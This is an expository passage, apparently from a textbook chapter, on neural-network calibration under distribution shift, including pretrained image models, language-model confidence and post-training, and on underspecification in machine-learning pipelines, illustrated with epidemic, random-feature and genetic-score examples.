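The task itself may explain part of the failure. An emergency patient can have the same recorded values as a planned admission, and no method could tell the two apart from those values alone. Such a patient also may not need flagging if the prediction is just as accurate. But a hospital that relied on these estimates to refer unfamiliar cases to a doctor would miss many of them, and it could not have foreseen this from good results on images of house numbers and blurred trucks.

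## Calibration of large pretrained models under shift

The image networks in Google's 2019 benchmark started from random weights and trained only on their own dataset. By 2021, many leading image models came from *pretraining*: engineers first train a large network on a broad collection of data and then adjust it on the task they care about, a step called *fine-tuning*. Matthias Minderer and colleagues on Google's Brain team wanted to know whether these newer models still become overconfident under shift. Their study, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, covers 180 models from 16 families. The main comparison is between seven of them:

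| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (Vision Transformer) | Attention between image patches | Large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers over image patches | Large labelled collections |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Large labelled collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Billions of social-media hashtags |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Photographs without labels |
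| CLIP | One convolutional and one ViT version | Images paired with text |
| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | None |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet or the networks Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. On ImageNet-C, accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the corruption increased, as in 2019. But the calibration of ViT and MLP-Mixer worsened so slowly that Minderer and colleagues considered their loss of accuracy the greater practical concern.

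The pattern was similar on newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2), on drawings and sculptures of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R), and on photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them (ImageNet-A). The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ordinary photographs also had the best combinations on these sets.

Minderer and colleagues compared different networks, while Ovadia and colleagues compared methods such as temperature scaling and dropout on the same network. This difference may explain why Minderer and colleagues' result seems to contradict the 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that good calibration on held-out data doesn't carry over to shifted data. Held-out calibration may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing an architecture but a poor one for choosing a correction method.

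### Size, pretraining and architecture

Within most model families, larger models were more accurate on ordinary photographs but slightly worse calibrated. One large ViT had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. Under heavy corruption, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. Size doesn't explain the differences between families, because ViT was better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy.

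More pretraining data made BiT models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, a 50-layer BiT had an ECE of 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Longer pretraining lowered the error of a larger BiT from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. These tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether more pretraining improves calibration under shift.

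The remaining possible explanation is architecture, since the two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, whereas ViT and MLP-Mixer can combine distant patches from the first layer. The researchers speculate that this difference in inductive bias (a model's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another) plays an important role. They reached this view mostly by ruling out other explanations, and no experiment changed the architecture while keeping everything else the same.

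The study also shows that, after temperature scaling, the number of bins used to compute ECE affected whether more accurate BiT models looked better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones. With more bins, chance adds more to the measured error, especially for less accurate models.

Small differences in ECE may not matter much in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models, one 8 percentage points more accurate and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, in a setting where the system can abstain for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

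### Plex and a broader definition of reliability

Calibration is only one thing that users need from a model. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, define a reliable model as one that works consistently across real-world settings. The team, from Google and Oxford, included several authors of the 2019 benchmark. They divide reliability into three areas:

- **Uncertainty:** the model's confidence should match its accuracy, and low confidence should identify likely mistakes and inputs from unknown classes.
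- **Robust generalisation:** predictions should stay accurate on held-out and shifted data.
- **Adaptation:** the model should learn new tasks from few labelled examples.

The researchers tested these on ten types of task across 40 image and text datasets. They wanted one model to do well on all the tasks without adjustments for each.

Plex adds two methods from earlier Google work to a pretrained model. It applies BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, in some of the later layers, and it uses a new last layer. In the text models, this layer is a Gaussian process, which makes predictions less confident far from the training examples. In the image models, it estimates the label noise for each input. The largest image model has about 325 million parameters and the largest text model about 880 million.

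On familiar images, Plex roughly halved ECE, which was already below 2.5%. On shifted images, it lowered ECE by roughly 3 percentage points. For text, the method affected calibration more than model size did. The medium-sized Plex was better calibrated on average than the largest plain model.

The gains in recognising unknown classes were mostly small. The table gives the AUC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images by confidence alone.

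| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Plain pretrained model | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 0.828 | 0.831 |

Pretraining seems to account for most of the good performance. Izmailov and colleagues' computationally intensive Bayesian sampler, used on a small network without pretraining, reached only 0.881 on the house numbers. But the pretraining data, up to four billion web images, probably included many house numbers, so these images are less novel to the pretrained model than to the earlier networks.

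Tran and colleagues also compared ensembles with larger single models. Moving up one model size took about four times as much computation, and the larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that a better single network can match an ensemble.

Plex did worst where the data looked least like its pretraining images. On retinal scans for diabetic eye disease, the best ensemble of networks trained from scratch was 91.6% accurate on familiar data, while the large Plex models reached 90.0% at most. When the scans came from different equipment and a different patient population, discarding more of the least certain cases, as a hospital might by referring them to a doctor, did not always improve accuracy on the rest. Beyond some point, it reduced accuracy.

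### Underconfidence and recalibration

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some newer image models are underconfident on ordinary data, meaning they are right more often than their confidence scores imply. The study compares ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which it calls current-generation models although all three date from about 2021–2022, with the older ResNet and ViT and with Swin Transformer. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

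The newer models became better calibrated under shift. On ImageNetV2, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the newer models' ECE changed little.

An invented example shows how this can happen without the model being any better at recognising its own mistakes:

| Images | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
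|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| Slightly blurred | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Heavily blurred | 50% | 55% | 63% |

Blurring images lowers accuracy faster than confidence. The original model is underconfident by 8 points on clean images, so blurring first shrinks the gap to 4 points, and under heavy blur the model is overconfident by only 5 points. Temperature scaling corrects the confidence on clean images but removes the underconfidence that had offset the effect of blurring, so the gap under heavy blur grows to 13 points.

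At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction, and more elaborate corrections also made calibration worse. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped on ImageNetV2 but made calibration worse on ImageNet-A. Recalibrating such a model on clean data is likely to make it more overconfident under severe shift.

Minderer and colleagues had described the same effect in 2021 in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent model family. These models were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and their calibration seemed to improve under corruption. After temperature scaling, however, it worsened with the shift, as it did in the other families. The likely cause was *label smoothing*, which trains a network to assign, say, 90% probability to the right class instead of 100%. Hekler and colleagues did not investigate the cause in their models,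 but name architecture, pretraining data and training techniques as possible causes.

Initial underconfidence does not fully explain the newer models' stability, because even after recalibration they generally had lower ECE under severe shift than the older ones. The robustness of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also weakens the earlier suggestion that avoiding convolutions keeps a model calibrated.

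The pattern changed again on four medical datasets (breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans). After fine-tuning, the convolutional models (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, every model's calibration error rose along with its classification error. They conclude that the stability on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, and not from the architecture.

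Fine-tuning can also make a model underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on new ones, and a single temperature can't correct both errors. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found this in CLIP after tuning it on 16 examples per class. CLIP can handle new classes because it classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes.

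### What confidence means for generated text

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D serve as confidences, like the class probabilities of an image classifier. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "The Danube" and "It's the Danube" divide the probability between them, so each wording can have a low probability even when the probabilities of all the wordings that name the Danube add up to nearly 1.

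Researchers therefore use several measures of confidence:

- **Token probability** is the probability of the answer's tokens, often averaged over the text. A variant called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct and takes the probability of the token "true".
- **Stated confidence** is a percentage or a phrase such as "very high" that the model writes when asked how sure it is.
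- **Agreement between samples** is the share of repeated answers with the same meaning. If seven of ten answers name the Danube, the confidence is 0.7.

These can differ for the same model and question, so a claim that a language model is calibrated has to specify the measure.

### Selective generation at Google

Ren, Luo, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied abstention to generated text. In *selective generation*, a system shows its summary or translation only when the predicted quality is high. They fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on BBC news articles and tested it on other news sites, online stories and chat conversations. In one failure, the model summarised some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

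The obvious warning signal is *perplexity*, which rises with the average negative log-probability of the output's tokens,

$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $x$ is the article and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the summary. High perplexity means low confidence. But the model tended to have *lower* perplexity on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles, and the AUC for separating the two was 0.424, worse than chance.

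Ren and colleagues instead measured how far an input or output lies from the training data. They averaged the model's internal values over the text to get a vector $z$, and fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the vectors of the training examples. The distance is

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

They then subtracted the same kind of distance to a broad collection of web text. A negative result means the text is closer to the training examples than to web text. Applied to the summaries, this score separated BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUC of 0.958, and from chat conversations with an AUC of 0.998.

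An unfamiliar article can still get a good summary, so the researchers also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Perplexity's tau was 0.256 on BBC articles but 0.068 on chat conversations. Across all rated summaries it was 0.300, and combining perplexity with the distance scores raised it to 0.422. With the combined score, the system mostly withheld summaries of conversations and online stories first and BBC summaries last.

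On BBC articles alone, the distance score barely correlated with quality (0.053 or less). The score mainly indicates a text's type of source, and perplexity is still needed to tell good summaries from bad ones within a familiar source. The models were small by later standards, and the researchers expected the method to work on models such as GPT-3 but did not test this.

### How post-training changes calibration

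Chat assistants go through *post-training* after they have learned to predict text. Developers train them on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. A model before this stage is a *base model*. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence as the token probability of each of the four options.

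| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

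(Numbers in brackets are parameter counts in billions.) Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Most of the increase in ECE remained without the chat format, so the format is only a small part of the cause.

Asking the models to state their confidence didn't fix the miscalibration. Qwen3 (30B)'s stated percentages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.676. The researchers asked about each of the four options, three of which were wrong, so a model that stated 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65.

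The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message, P(True) fell by an average of 15.8 percentage points and confidence on a verbal scale fell by 26.8. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This method needs no retraining. It lowered ECE by an average of 0.098 for P(True) and 0.261 for the verbal scale, although with P(True) it made almost no difference for Qwen3 (4B).

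*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examined agreement between samples. The Apple team tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration of base models by the training loss. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving that answer less probability, and long pretraining should make such easy improvements. To do this, the model must predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes that difficult because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't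 written yet, and base models that reasoned this way also lost their calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only part of this argument, but the experiments fit it.

Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to keep probabilities honest. Suppose that on some kind of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and that the model gives A with probability $q$. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

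$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The model then always answers A, so its samples agree completely although it is right only 60% of the time. The pretraining loss, $-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$, is lowest at $q=0.6$.

The same kind of reward discourages abstention. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score.

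The usual post-training rewards tend to damage calibration, but there is some evidence that a different reward can avoid this. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's token-level confidence as the reward and reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes keeping the reward for correct answers and adding a second one, which encourages correct samples to agree with the other samples and incorrect ones to disagree.

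### Unfamiliar questions and wording

All of these language-model results come from standard question sets, and good calibration there may not extend to unusual tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation assumes that each set of test questions resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. Miscalibration on a rare kind of question would hardly affect the training loss, so pretraining would do little to correct it. Their theory therefore gives no assurance of good calibration on rare questions, where a user would most want a warning.

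Even rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (2023) on paraphrases of the same questions. The chat version's answers varied more with the phrasing, while the base version was already well calibrated on single phrasings. If newer chat models behave the same way, agreement among repeated answers to one phrasing will overstate their certainty, and asking the question in several ways would be a fairer test.

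## What underspecification means

Disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble is a sign that an input is unusual. The members are trained on the same data with the same code, and their held-out scores are nearly equal. Someone who trains and deploys a single network could have ended up with any of them, and the held-out score provides no basis for choosing among them. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 and called it *underspecification*.

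### Pipelines and the near-optimal set

A *pipeline* is the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model. The 2022 journal version of the paper explicitly includes validation as well as training. Validation is the check that engineers run before they accept a model, usually a test on held-out data.

The *near-optimal set*, written $\mathcal F^*$, contains the models that the pipeline could return with practically equal held-out error. One way to write this is

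$$\mathcal F^*=\bigl\{f \text{ that the pipeline can return}:\ R_P(f)\le R_{\min}+\varepsilon\bigr\},$$

where $R_P(f)$ is the error rate on the training distribution $P$, $R_{\min}$ is the lowest error rate that any of these models reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small for anyone to care about. It makes little sense to set $\varepsilon$ below the standard error of the held-out test, because the test can't reliably separate models that are closer than that.

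A pipeline is *underspecified* when $\mathcal F^*$ contains many different models. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. If we know only that $x+y=10$, then $(5,5)$ and $(9,1)$ are equally good solutions. Either one works if we need only the sum, but if we later need $x-y$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 8.

Having many solutions is also harmless if they all make the same predictions, as when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. It is a problem when different inductive biases lead the models in $\mathcal F^*$ to different predictions on new kinds of input. Even if some of them would behave well after deployment, the pipeline cannot identify which ones.

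D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. An engineer may want a medical model to work with any brand of camera, but a pipeline that only tests held-out images from the old cameras doesn't enforce this. Whether the model meets the requirement can then depend on the random seed, the order of the training examples or even the hardware.

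Collecting more data from the same source doesn't necessarily help. If two models have the same error rate on $P$, the engineer can't use examples from $P$ to decide between them, no matter how many there are.

### Structural failure

Some failures under shift have causes other than underspecification. In what D'Amour and colleagues call a *structural failure*, the best model for the training data is the wrong one for deployment.

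Their example comes from dermatology. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin with surgical ink beside a lesion they consider suspicious, and a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues found that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on these marks. The doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, such as how quickly the lesion had grown. In that case, the ink carries information about the diagnosis that is nowhere else in the photograph, so the best predictor on the training data must use it. But a network that helps make the diagnosis will be given photographs of lesions that nobody has marked yet.

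Suppose a network that ignores the ink is right on 88% of held-out photographs, and one that uses it is right on 93%. Every model in $\mathcal F^*$ then relies on ink, so a pipeline that works as intended will reject the sound model, which ignores it.

Suppose a network must tell trucks from frogs, and every truck in the training data stands on a road while every frog sits on a leaf. A network that recognises shapes and one that recognises backgrounds can both be right 99% of the time. Both then belong to $\mathcal F^*$, although only the first will recognise a truck parked on a lawn. In this case the unsound model scores no better than the sound one on the held-out test, and the engineer could get either.

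D'Amour and colleagues argue that many tasks where machine learning does well resemble the second case. In most photographs, the object alone gives enough information to identify it, so a model can ignore everything else and score just as well on the held-out test.

Making the lesion network ignore ink lowers its held-out accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the engineer must be willing to accept a worse test score to prevent that failure. The engineer can make the other network ignore backgrounds without lowering its held-out accuracy.

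### Telling the two failures apart

To find out which failure they have, engineers can train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and test every copy on shifted inputs. If the failure is structural, training pushes every copy towards the same unsound solution, so all of them should get worse by about the same amount. If the pipeline is underspecified, the copies can settle on different solutions and their results should diverge. With invented numbers, the results for the two examples might look like this:

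| Task | Held-out accuracy, four seeds | Accuracy under shift, four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, no ink in use | 93%, 93%, 93%, 93% | 74%, 75%, 74%, 74% |
| Trucks and frogs, new backgrounds | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 97%, 61%, 88%, 72% |

The spread in accuracy must be larger than chance in sampling the test images would produce. With 2,000 shifted images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the differences among the lesion networks could be due to chance. The differences among the other four networks are far too large for that.

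Divergence is strong evidence of underspecification, but similar results are weaker evidence of a structural failure. If backgrounds are easier to learn than shapes, all four seeds could produce networks that rely on backgrounds and fail alike, even though a sound model with the same held-out accuracy exists. Changing the seed explores only the part of $\mathcal F^*$ that the training method tends to reach. A pipeline can also have both problems, in which case all the copies get worse, but some much more than others.

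### The Rashomon effect and related ideas

Statisticians had long known that very different models can fit the same data equally well. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which four people report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories of what happened.

Breiman's simplest example is a regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He shows three such equations in which only one variable appears more than once, so a reader would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. In his experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could also give a quite different tree with almost the same test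 error.

He also reported once training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The 2020 experiments had a very similar design, though D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, admits that he noticed the similarity only after finishing the project.

Breiman was mainly concerned with interpretation. If several models fit equally well, a scientist shouldn't treat one of them as a description of how nature works. D'Amour considers underspecification the same phenomenon and argues that it also matters to people who only want to automate a task. A bank may not care how its credit-scoring model works, but it may require that the scores not depend on sensitive personal characteristics, which a held-out test does not check.

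D'Amour thinks underspecification got worse as models became more accurate. The gains in image recognition and language processing came from larger and more flexible models, which have more ways to predict well, including by using features of an image that people can't see or would consider secondary. Greater accuracy might have been expected to reduce the problem, since a model that reproduces nature's outputs almost perfectly might have to reproduce its workings too.

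He compares the Rashomon effect to a *lack of identification* in causal inference, though he notes that the analogy is inexact. If ice-cream sales and sunburn rise and fall together, one might cause the other, or sunshine might cause both. More data on the same two quantities would not show which explanation is right.

The comparison also explains his doubts about averaging, which Breiman had proposed as a partial fix. Averaging two contradictory causal explanations that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right one. In the 2020 study, averaging several models could improve behaviour under new conditions, but where the models varied a lot, the average could do worse than the best of them. This is consistent with the Brier score formula for ensembles, which guarantees only that the ensemble improves on its members' average score.

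Underspecification overlaps with *predictive multiplicity*, which Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied in 2019. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same person. For example, two credit models that each misjudge 10% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% of them. Underspecification does not require any disagreement on familiar cases. The shape network and the background network could agree on every held-out photograph and still differ on a truck parked on a lawn.

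In *shortcut learning*, which Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020, a model relies on a feature that works on the held-out test but isn't part of the intended solution. The term describes what one model has learned, whereas underspecification is a property of the pipeline. Ink marks and backgrounds are both shortcuts, but only the backgrounds illustrate underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues agree with Geirhos and colleagues that seemingly arbitrary parts of a pipeline can favour one solution over another, and add that pipelines that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different shortcuts.

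The idea of many equally good models was not new in 2020. Breiman had shown that his 32 solutions gave different pictures of the data, but he did not report how they performed under changed conditions. The 2020 paper's main contribution was to measure the consequences in systems close to those that companies and hospitals use, including image, medical and language models. For each system, the researchers chose a practical requirement that the held-out test doesn't check and designed a *stress test* for it, such as measuring accuracy on pixelated images. They then trained several copies that in most cases differed only in their random seed. The copies' held-out scores were nearly identical, but their stress-test results varied substantially more, sometimes by an order of magnitude.

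### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

The paper begins with simpler models, in which one can see exactly what the data leave open. One of them is the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of size $N$ into susceptible people $S$, infected people $I$ and people who have recovered, $Z$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\,b\,\frac{I}{N}\,S,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=b\,\frac{I}{N}\,S-\frac{I}{D},\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=\frac{I}{D}.$$

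Here $b$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The researchers generated an epidemic from these equations, fitted $b$ and $D$ to the early infection counts, and used the fitted values to forecast the rest. Since the equations were exactly right, any error in the forecast had to come from the values of $b$ and $D$.

Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

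$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\Bigl(b-\frac1D\Bigr)I .$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $b-1/D$, and the early data determine only this difference, so any values of $b$ and $D$ that give the right difference fit the data.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.15 per day, which doubles them about every 4.6 days. A transmission rate of 0.25 with an infectious period of 10 days gives this growth ($0.25-0.1=0.15$), and so does a transmission rate of 0.65 with an infectious period of 2 days ($0.65-0.5=0.15$). If 10 people per million are infected at the start, both versions predict about 900 per million after 30 days, with a difference of less than 2%. Ordinary errors in counting cases would hide this difference.

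What happens later depends on $R=bD$, the number of people whom one infected person infects while everyone else is still susceptible. Dividing the equation for $I$ by the one for $S$ and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the infected share $i$ in terms of the susceptible share $s$:

$$i=1-s+\frac{\ln s}{R}.$$

Infections peak when each infected person infects exactly one other, which happens at $s=1/R$. The share of people infected at the peak is therefore

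$$i_{\max}=1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}.$$

| Transmission rate $b$ | Infectious period $D$ | Early growth per day | $R$ | Infected at the peak | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 days | 0.15 | 2.5 | 23% | 89% |
| 0.65 | 2 days | 0.15 | 1.3 | 3% | 42% |

If a hospital prepares for the second epidemic and the first occurs, it will face about eight times as many infected people at the peak as it planned for. Averaging the two peaks gives 13%, which is wrong for both epidemics.

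A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because both versions would pass a check against random days set aside from the first month. The shift here is the passage of time, since the forecast is for a stage of the epidemic when many people are no longer susceptible.

In the paper's example, two fitted versions match the early data equally well but predict peaks that are "orders of magnitude apart". The fitting method starts from a guess for $D$ and adjusts the parameters until the error is small, and the researchers show that changing this guess produces a wide range of forecasts. The guess plays the same role as a neural network's random seed. More early counts would hardly narrow the range, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would determine $D$, and the growth rate would then determine $b$.

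### A shift aimed at one of two equal models

The epidemic model has only two unknown parameters. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings can fit the training data perfectly. To analyse this case mathematically, D'Amour and colleagues used a *random-feature model*, a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the output weights $\theta$:

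$$f_W(x)=\theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx),$$

where $W$ is the matrix of random hidden weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit. Drawing a new $W$ corresponds to changing the random seed.

They compared two such models, with independent random weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and showed that both have the same expected error on inputs from the original distribution. They then shifted the average of the inputs slightly, in the direction that most increased the first model's error. In models with many hidden units, this could triple the first model's error while barely changing the second's.

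A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's proof, makes the result easier to understand. Suppose that the input has $d$ independent components with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the first model's mistake on an input $x$ is $a_1^{\top}x$ for some vector $a_1$. Its average squared error is then $\|a_1\|^2$. If every input moves by a fixed vector $\delta$, the error becomes

$$\|a_1\|^2+(a_1^{\top}\delta)^2 .$$

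The error increases most when $\delta$ points along $a_1$. A shift of length $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ in that direction triples the error to $3\|a_1\|^2$. With $d=80$, that shift is only 16% of the length of a typical input, which is about 8.9.

The second model makes mistakes of the same size along a different vector, $a_2$. If the angle between the two vectors is $\varphi$, the same shift multiplies its error by $1+2\cos^2\varphi$. Two random directions in 80 dimensions are almost at right angles, with $\cos^2\varphi$ about 1/80 on average, so the second model's error would grow by only about 2.5%. A held-out test measures the lengths of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are equal, but does not measure their directions.

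The two models in the paper learned from the same examples, so their mistakes may be more closely related than this calculation assumes. A larger limitation is that the researchers designed the shift to hurt one model. The result proves that models with equal held-out error can react very differently to the same small shift, but it doesn't show how often shifts outside the laboratory have this effect.

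### Genetic scores for eye pressure

The paper's third simple example uses a shift between real groups of people. A *polygenic risk score* predicts a trait from a person's DNA by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. It is a linear model,

$$\text{score}=\sum_j \beta_j x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of variant $j$ that the person carries and $\beta_j$ is its estimated effect. Such scores have been successful in some settings but often do worse in populations other than the one that supplied the training data.

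Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so they are strongly correlated and it is hard to tell which of them influences the trait. Geneticists commonly sort them into clusters and use one representative from each. The choice of representative makes little difference in the training population, because the members of a cluster carry almost the same information. Different choices therefore produce many scores that all belong to $\mathcal F^*$.

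But correlations between variants can differ between populations. Suppose that variant A influences the trait, its neighbour B does not, and both vary equally. If their correlation is 0.98 in the training population, a score that uses B captures 96% of the variation that A causes. In a population where the correlation is 0.5, the same score with the same weight captures only 2%. A score that uses A works equally well in both populations if A has the same effect in each.

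To see how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health records, to build 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside the eye. They trained the predictors on a mostly British group, using a different set of representatives from the clusters for each. For one predictor, they chose the representatives with the standard rule from a popular software tool.

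All 1,000 predictors performed about equally well on held-out British data, though the standard rule did slightly better than the random choices. Performance varied far more on a group the researchers label "non-British", where the standard rule did no better than the rest. Performance in the two groups was very weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.20).

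As a rough guide, if performance in each group follows a bell curve, the best of the 1,000 predictors on the British test would typically rank around the 67th percentile in the other group. A predictor picked at random would rank at the 50th percentile on average, so the British test helps, but it doesn't predict most of the variation in the other group. The example requires only correlated inputs and a second population in which the correlations are different, not neural networks or an artificial shift.

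## Underspecification in image, medical and language models

In the epidemic and genetic examples, it is clear exactly which quantities the data do not determine. But a deep network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it has learned shapes or backgrounds. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues therefore tested deep networks by experiment.

### Retraining and stress-testing

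The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several models with the same pipeline, changing only something that engineers would not consider a design decision, usually the random seed.
2. Confirm that the held-out scores are practically equal, so that all the models belong to the near-optimal set $\mathcal F^*$ and any of them could have been the finished product.
3. Pick a requirement that matters in use but that the held-out test doesn't check, and measure it with a stress test.
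4. Compare the stress-test results of the different models.

The researchers looked at how large the differences between models on stress tests were compared with the differences in held-out score, and whether they were unpredictable or systematic. The differences are unpredictable if a model's held-out score, or its result on another stress test, gives little indication of how it will do. A systematic difference can matter to users even if it does not show up in the average. For example, two models may have the same accuracy on a new kind of input while one is consistently more confident.

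The paper uses three kinds of stress test. A *stratified* test divides an ordinary test set into groups, such as by patients' skin type, and compares the model's accuracy across them. It requires no new images, but some groups may be small, and someone has to record each example's group.

A *shifted* test measures average performance on data from a different distribution, such as pixelated photographs or scans from a new camera. This comes closest to what happens after deployment, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show which feature of the new data caused it.

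A *contrastive* test changes one thing about an input and compares the model's two outputs. If $T$ is the change, such as replacing "he" with "she", the test examines

$$f(T(x))-f(x)$$

over many inputs $x$. This isolates a single influence, and it works even if nobody knows the right answer. A bank can check that changing an applicant's first name leaves the credit score alone without knowing whether the applicant will repay. The risk is that the altered inputs are unnatural, in which case the model's response to them may say little about its behaviour on real ones.

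| Task | Models | What differed between them | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 50 | Random seed | Corrupted images, ObjectNet |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 30 | Fine-tuning seed and starting values of the last layer | Corrupted images, ObjectNet |
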